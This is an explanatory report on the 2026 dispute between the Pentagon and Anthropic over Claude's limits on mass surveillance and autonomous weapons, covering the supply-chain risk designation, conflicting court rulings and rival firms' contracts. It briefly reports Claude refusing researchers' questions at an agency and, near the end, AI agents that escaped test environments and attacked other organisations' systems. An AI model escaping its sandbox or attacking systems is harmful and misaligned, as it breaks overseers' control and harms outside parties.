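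By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to allow military use of their AI for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not agreed and that officials were considering ending the Pentagon's relationship with the company. One official told Axios that the government would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price".

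Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. According to AP's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company's AI* (2026), he gave Amodei until Friday to open Claude to unrestricted military use or risk losing the contract. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* gives the deadline as 5:01 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei publicly refused on Thursday 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

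On the Friday, President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and he allowed six months for another provider to take over its work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) dates Hegseth's formal determination, made under two separate statutes, to 3 March. Anthropic received a letter the next day, and the department announced the designation on 5 March.

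The two sides had kept talking that week. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, described productive conversations about serving the department within the two limits or, failing that, about a smooth handover. He also apologised for the tone of an internal post that he had written within hours of the Friday announcements and that had leaked the day before his statement. KIOS (2026), in *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, judged that the department's announcement appeared to end the chance of further negotiation.

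### Why the talks failed

The department said the dispute was about one principle, the military's freedom to use technology for all lawful purposes, and that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". In NPR's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), Jerry McGinn, who studies the defence industry at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave a practical reason to resist. He said contractors don't usually tell the department how to use their products, because the two sides would then have to negotiate use cases for every contract.

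Officials feared both that Claude might refuse a task and that Anthropic might interfere with one. In court, the government produced evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also showed that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. The department argued that a refusal during an active operation could lead to deaths. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. It also reports that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, after deployment. The government's remaining concern was what Anthropic might build into a model during training or add in an update.

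Anthropic gave a different account. Amodei said the limits covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He had offered to work with the department to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but it had not accepted. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) claims that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

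The evidence about the potential operation fits poorly with Amodei's claim, unless Anthropic was describing a type of use rather than objecting to a mission. But it doesn't show that either limit ever stopped a mission. The refusals at the agency are a separate problem, because they came from how Claude behaved, which an "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't by itself have changed. The department's worry about reliability was reasonable, but dropping the two exceptions would have addressed only part of it.

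The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed little in practice about surveillance. OpenAI, which was negotiating with the department at the same time, said officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, a ban would have restricted the department little, though officials could argue that this made it unnecessary. But Amodei was concerned about surveillance that is still legal, such as combining purchased records, and the two sides disagreed about who should decide those cases.

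In a later CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said Anthropic's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Neither is among the two exceptions that Anthropic described in February. He may have meant the company's general usage policy, since he complained that the department's contractors couldn't use Claude for such work either. If so, he was objecting to more than the limits over which the talks had failed.

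### What each measure could cost Anthropic

Cancelling the contract was the mildest measure. It would cost Anthropic at most $200 million, and investors valued the company at $380 billion. Amodei said Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Having accepted that loss for one policy, Anthropic was unlikely to abandon another policy to avoid a similar loss.

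Trump's order also required civilian agencies to stop using Claude, even if they were content with Anthropic's terms. These agencies had no part in the dispute over weapons. The order threatened the rest of Anthropic's federal business, including its work at the National Laboratories, where the company says it was the first frontier developer to deploy models.

The ban on contractors could have cost Anthropic far more, depending on how broadly it applied. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth wanted to bar all companies that worked for the Pentagon, and those companies' partners, from doing any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon, and they also sell Anthropic computing power or offer Claude to their own customers. If they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic might have struggled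 to run its models at all.

Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban. The letter of 4 March was much narrower. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, so a contractor could still use Claude in work for other customers. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and the company said it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other providers.

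Even the narrow version put pressure on many firms. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the department asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products, although they didn't have to do so unless a contracting officer directed them in writing. A cautious firm might drop Claude everywhere so that it wouldn't have to prove where it was using it. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report based on Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has confirmed that estimate, and Anthropic has an interest in a high figure. If it is even roughly right, the loss is at least ten times the maximum value of the cancelled contract.

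Democrats and Republicans criticised the designation because the government had previously used it only for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, called it a dangerous misuse of the power. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said it looked like "massive overreach" that would make it harder for the military to buy the best technology.

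Trump and Hegseth also denounced Anthropic publicly alongside the formal steps. In a post quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Trump called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". In a post reproduced in Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), Hegseth accused the company of "duplicity" and of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Such attacks can drive away customers who fear offending the government, and they make it harder for either side to compromise without embarrassment, but they can also win a company sympathy. Harris and Cho report both caution among contractors and a surge in public use of Claude.

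Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an early Cold War law that lets the government require companies to give its orders priority. According to DW, he presented this as an alternative to excluding Anthropic from government supply chains. Amodei understood it as a threat to force the removal of the safeguards. Using the Act would have let Anthropic keep the revenue but lose control of its commitment, and it would have been the only measure that achieved the department's aim without the company's consent. But it is uncertain whether the power to prioritise government orders also lets the government make a company change its product.

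Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as essential. The department could answer that relying on an essential product is dangerous when the supplier might withhold it. That explains why officials would want to either compel Anthropic or replace it, but not why they needed to restrict contractors who could have replaced Claude themselves.

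### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's post. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company claimed to share both of Anthropic's limits and to have added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms and had told the government it opposed the designation of Anthropic. Google's agreement followed in April. The Information reported its wording, and Reuters relayed that report in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify it.

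| | Mass domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits | No use, even where current law permits it | No use in fully autonomous weapons while models remain unreliable |
| OpenAI's first published terms | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, by reference to existing law | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
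| Google's reported terms | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight and control | The same wording, which includes target selection |
| Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | No published clause; "lawful operational use" | No published clause; "lawful operational use" |

OpenAI's contract permitted all lawful purposes, and its restrictions, such as the clause on weapons, mostly restated existing rules. No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not clearly mean that a person must approve each attack. A weapon could therefore comply with the directive and OpenAI's clause but violate Anthropic's limit.

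The surveillance clause had a similar gap. It listed the Fourth Amendment and several intelligence laws, but these do not rule out the warrantless data purchases that Amodei had pointed out. OpenAI added language on purchased data two days later. It also said its contract would hold the department to current standards even if the law or policy later changed. But only the weapons directive carries a date in the clauses OpenAI published, so these clauses offer limited protection if guidelines are rewritten, as Rozenshtein feared.

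OpenAI relied more on technical control than on these clauses. It would run the model only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place, and have engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model installed on the weapon itself. Running the model only in the cloud does keep it out of weapons that must operate without a connection, but a connected weapon could in principle take instructions from a server. In one respect, OpenAI's arrangement gave the vendor more power than a written limit would, because its software could block a request. If the department accepted that from OpenAI, fear of a refusal during an operation cannot fully explain why it rejected Anthropic's terms.

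Google reportedly gave the government more control. Its agreement required it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and gave it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The words "should not" are weaker than a ban, and the exception for human oversight appears to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, whereas Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance had no such exception. Fortune (2026) reported that Google told its staff it "proudly" works with the military.

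On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Fortune reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to "any lawful purpose", but the department published none of the agreements' clauses.

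Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the department had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic in February. If a rival received a limit that officials had denied to Anthropic, the principle they cited was not the whole reason for the break. Warren also cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its reservations. Whatever officials intended, the agreements reduced the military's dependence on Claude, which weakened Anthropic's bargaining position.

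### How the military stopped using Claude

The designation took effect "immediately", but the military could not stop using Claude at once. Manson and Eastland reported in March, in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, that US forces were still using it in the war with Iran, which had begun just as the talks collapsed. People familiar with the matter told them that Claude had become central to those operations through Maven. Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required.

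Replacing Claude was slow because other systems had come to depend on it. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) described the work as messy and potentially costly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that on 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran to another model. These difficulties support the department's concern about relying on one supplier. But the department kept using Claude in a war, which suggests that officials did not think it was too dangerous to use in the meantime.

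The administration was also "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic, Curi (2026) reported on 3 September in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the comments in the headline. A week later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was still fast-tracking the migration and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. It had set 30 September as the deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic, about a month after Hegseth's original six-month deadline.

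That autumn a spokesperson announced that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. But when CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. He did not rule out other uses. In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws, as a separate national security matter for the whole government.

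The pressure removed Claude from military operations but did not make Anthropic change its terms. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, which addresses its complaint about dependence, and as far as outsiders can tell, none of them has the same two limits. OpenAI's public position comes closest. In July it repeated that its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

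The designation remains in dispute. A California judge struck down one version in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk, citing the September ruling.

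## What have the courts said about punishing a company for its safety limits?

Two federal courts have ruled on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic and reached opposite results. In August 2026, a judge in San Francisco held that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them. In September, an appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon could exclude Claude because Anthropic controls what the model will and won't do. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so neither case was about whether the Pentagon has to buy Claude.

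### Why there are two cases

On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, began as part of the 2011 defence authorisation act and lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets the head of any executive agency exclude a risky product from that agency's purchases.

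Companies challenge the two kinds of designation in different courts. A challenge to a § 4713 designation goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under a provision that Anthropic (2026) cited in its petition of 9 March. Section 3252 has no such route, so Anthropic sued over that designation the same day in the federal trial court for Northern California. There it could also challenge Trump's order that every agency stop using its products and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it.

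Sections 3252 and 4713 define a supply-chain risk differently. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin quotes the § 3252 definition, which covers "the risk that an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 also mentions sabotage and malicious functions, but it covers acts by "any person" instead of "an adversary", and its catch-all phrase is "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". A company that openly trains its model to refuse a task is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but easier to describe as a person manipulating how a product operates.

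Section 3252 also bars federal courts from reviewing the government's action if the government limits disclosure of its reasons. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar, partly because it may cover only the decision to keep the reasons secret. The government then filed its whole record on the court's public docket, which left it little room to rely on secrecy.

### The first rulings, in March and April

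On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a plaintiff who will probably win. It stopped the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. According to *ICYMI*, a law firm's summary, she wrote that the orders appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation". The injunction did not require the department to use Claude, and officials could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay.

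Anthropic had meanwhile asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation until the court decided the case. On 8 April three judges refused, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

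That order decided only who should bear the risk until the final ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the final ruling, was one of the three judges. The judges already described the dispute differently from Lin. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that they said Anthropic's refusal, rather than its public criticism, prompted the designation.

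The two orders together produced a partial ban. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the department reviewed its own designation in June and upheld it. Anthropic filed a second petition, which the D.C. Circuit merged with the first.

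### Lin's judgment for Anthropic

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, meaning that Lin thought the undisputed facts settled them without a trial. The main claim was retaliation. The First Amendment protects speech against the government, and a company that says officials punished it for speaking must prove three things:

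1. It engaged in speech or other conduct that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

The government argued that a dispute over contract terms involves no speech. Lin rejected this, citing *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because it campaigned for gun rights. The Supreme Court held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not coerce them into doing so to punish the group's views. It allowed the lawsuit to continue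 without deciding whether the accusations were true. It also rejected Vullo's argument that the First Amendment didn't apply because she had acted only against business relationships, and Lin applied the same reasoning to contract negotiations.

Hegseth's order to contractors closely resembles the conduct in *Vullo*, because he used his power over other companies to isolate Anthropic, whose views he had just attacked. The case fits less well when a department merely stops buying a product, since that doesn't pressure anyone else. Lin cited *Vullo* only for the narrower point that government pressure on business dealings can violate the right to free speech.

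The judge found plenty of evidence of motive. Hegseth's announcement condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's four-page memo, which contained the government's entire rationale, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. The record contained no sign of a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

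The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the government's lawyers also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and that fear would have applied even if the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms. She also pointed to an email of 4 March, the day after the designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

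Hegseth's February ultimatum points the other way, because it tied the designation to a refusal before Amodei published his statement, although the press was already covering the quarrel. The statement both criticised the department and rejected its terms, so its timing can't show which of the two Hegseth was punishing. But the ultimatum also weakens the government's case. A saboteur could sign too, so if a signature would have removed the danger, officials can't have been worried about sabotage.

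Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), they weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in getting its work done. Lin held that this test covers decisions such as ending a contract or refusing to award one, but not a permanent government-wide ban combined with an order to private companies. She added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* anyway.

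The § 3252 designation also failed for other reasons. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that states its terms openly. The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide flaws in a future version, but she observed that many software vendors could do that, and the department tests each new model before using it. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he named none in his letters. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating with the company, and he finished one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

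Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The government must normally give a company notice and a hearing before it damages the company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for contracts. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a firm that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company".

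The government won only minor points, including the dismissal of a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Thayer opposed the ruling but agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee, chosen by George H. W. Bush.

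The majority's reasoning depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage, malicious code and similar threats. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates how Claude works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the statute depends on what the company does, regardless of why.

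This reading let the majority rule for the Pentagon without contradicting Lin on § 3252. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the judges had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, because a statute about an "adversary" requires a bad motive and one about "any person" does not.

Katsas also thought Hegseth's fear was reasonable. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Military Times, 2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic's control over training and updates was enough for the judges, who also cited Claude's past refusals.

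Lin's findings make those refusals look less important. She found that they occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the version for national security customers. She also found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department. The majority's reading of "manipulate" fits a refusal trained into the model better than a promise in a contract. Katsas connected the two by accepting that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would train Claude to refuse work that officials considered authorised.

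Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words show which threats it meant to address. The list in § 4713 supports him, because "otherwise manipulate" follows acts such as sabotage, and courts often interpret a catch-all phrase by the examples before it. Katsas can reply that Congress could have used the narrower wording of § 3252 in 2018 but chose different words.

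Other suppliers worry about how broad the ruling is. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain. Every software company arranges how its product operates, and many products block some uses. On the majority's reading, even the safety software that OpenAI runs for the Pentagon could count as manipulation, though an agency would still have to find that excluding the product was necessary for national security.

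The judges' questions in May raised a similar problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's concern that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao's remark that it was "a fundamental black box", but both descriptions fit every large language model. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind.

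Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports the free speech holding that Hegseth acted because Anthropic rejected contract terms, not because of what it said. The majority also excused the department's procedural failings as harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning rewards officials for making up their minds in advance, although it also spares the courts from ordering a hearing whose outcome is already certain.

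Henderson had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she dissented on the ground that Anthropic did meet the statute's definition of a risk. That was the majority's position and would be a strange reason to side with Anthropic, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

### Punishment for criticism, or for refusing a deal?

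The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, but their findings on motive are hard to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same failed negotiation. Lin found that he would not have acted as he did without Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas and Rao found that he acted because the company refused his terms.

The courts differed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin considered a ban covering agencies with no role in defence and a boycott covering business unconnected to the military. Worries about military software can't explain either, and she treated the § 3252 designation as part of the same campaign. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a designation that keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. A security reason is more believable for a measure that narrow.

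Refusal is also hard to separate from speech. A company that rejects a contract term usually gives a reason, and a reason about mass surveillance is political speech. If officials may punish the refusal, they can punish almost any company that explains itself this way, as long as they leave its opinions out of the paperwork. But if a public explanation made the refusal immune from punishment, any contractor could protect a commercial demand by issuing a press release. Lin's approach avoids giving contractors that protection, because she let the department stop buying and objected only to the further penalties. The D.C. Circuit's approach does little to stop officials from punishing a company for its speech while citing only its refusal.

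### What remains in force

| Government measure | Ruling | Current effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin: retaliation, and no due process | The agencies that carried it out may not enforce it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Lin: the same, and no statute allows it | None |
| Designation under § 3252 | Lin: outside the statute, retaliatory and arbitrary | None |
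| Designation under § 4713 | D.C. Circuit: lawful | The department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in department work |

Lin's judgment matters more to most of Anthropic's customers because it lets them keep buying Claude for civilian and private work, but the Pentagon needed only one valid designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority turned a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the notice that § 4713 requires, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own decisions on due process, and that the judges ignored clear evidence of retaliation. The due process argument looks promising because the same court insisted on notice in its Hesai decision in August.

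Foretek reports that the government, in its answer of 18 November, said the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts turn down most requests to take a case. The D.C. Circuit had not decided on the request by 20 November.

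The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced that temporary injunction, so the government would need a new appeal to overturn her findings. It is unclear whether the government has filed one.

### What companies and officials can now do

Officials may not punish a company for criticising the government's plans for AI or for publicly explaining its usage restrictions. The restrictions themselves have much weaker protection. Neither court held that a limit on what a model may do is itself speech, and Lin expressly left open Anthropic's broader claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. An agency that dislikes a usage restriction can decline to buy the product or end the contract through ordinary procurement.

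Under the September ruling, an agency can go further and use § 4713 to stop its contractors from using the product in their work for the agency. Because challenges under that statute go to the D.C. Circuit, the majority's reading will apply nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's judgment binds the parties to her case, but other trial judges need not follow it.

Officials run the greatest legal risk when they go beyond refusing to buy from a company and punish it in other ways, as Trump and Hegseth did. The principle in *Vullo* applies whatever policy the official favours, so it would also protect a company from an official who wanted stricter limits and told banks or cloud providers to cut it off until it agreed.

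Officials also weakened their case by explaining their reasons on social media, as Lin's findings on motive show. A future secretary who wanted to punish a critic could write a dry memo about unreliable software and invoke § 4713 alone. The company would then have to prove a hidden motive to a court that, for now, accepts refusal of a contract term as sufficient reason.

No court has decided whether § 4713 covers a supplier that writes a limit into its contract but delivers a model that never refuses. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts have not ruled on whether he could have forced Anthropic to remove its safeguards. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin said the First Amendment already forbids it.

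## What other means do officials have of pressing AI companies?

Few officials can declare a supplier a security risk, but many can write purchasing terms, open an investigation, invoke competition law or criticise a company in public. US officials used all of these on AI companies in 2025 and 2026, sometimes to loosen safety commitments and sometimes to tighten them. In the harshest measure, officials demanded stronger safeguards through an export order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

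### Purchasing rules

A president can tell federal agencies what to buy without a new law, as Trump did on 23 July 2025 in an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order lets agencies buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking", meaning accurate and open about uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. It lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the agendas to be kept out, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Sacks called diversity, equity, and inclusion the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

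The guidance that carries out the order is milder than the order's title suggests. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued it that December as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. The agency may also ask which outputs the safety filters block, what the vendor's bias tests found, and what the vendor changed to satisfy any government other than the federal one, which would include California and the European Union. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the fault, the agency can end the contract. Agencies are encouraged, but not required, to apply the guidance to national security systems. It expires after two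 years unless the budget director extends it.

Few safety commitments conflict with these rules. Refusing to help make a nerve agent, for example, isn't a partisan judgement. Filters on hate speech or election falsehoods are more likely to conflict, because officials may see them as political even if companies consider them safety measures, and Vought's memo doesn't define "ideological dogmas". But the memo allows a developer to build in an ideological judgement if users ask for it or can readily find out about it. A company can therefore keep a contested value as long as it publishes it, so the order may do more to increase disclosure than to loosen filters.

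Enforcement also looks weak. Merve Hickok objects in Lawfare that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies hardly have to check existing contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026), a notice to contracting officers about the new rules, is dated 8 May, about eight weeks after that deadline.

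In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft AI clause that came closer to the Pentagon's demand. It would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that contractors would have had to make their AI suppliers agree as well, and links the wording to the term that Anthropic had just refused. A vendor with limits on surveillance would have had to drop them or risk losing civilian government contracts too.

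After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period and then published a new draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft allows the government to use a model only for the purposes in the contract, and only with the features the vendor sells commercially. It keeps the requirement for unbiased AI but drops an explicit reference to diversity programmes. An agency would also have to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before charging it the cost of removing its model. By commenting on a draft, companies won roughly what Anthropic couldn't win from Hegseth. It helped that they objected together, before any official had staked his reputation on the wording.

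### Investigations

Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony, and state attorneys general can investigate companies under consumer-protection law. Republicans used these powers early on to ask about political bias. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech through AI. In July Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers.

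Letters like these press companies to relax the filters or training the sender suspects, since that is the easiest way to satisfy him. They take little effort to send, but the recipients have to search their records and pay lawyers. A company might change a model to avoid another letter even if it expects to win any lawsuit.

By autumn 2026 the main federal investigation concerned harm. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. The FTC sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according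 to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also wanted marketing materials and planned to question top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

The FTC's questions put pressure on companies to tighten their safeguards. They concerned AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, not agents that refused too much. A company that had overstated its safeguards could face a deception case. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported such incidents themselves. Punishing them for what they disclosed could lead other companies to disclose less, or to make promises too vague to prove false.

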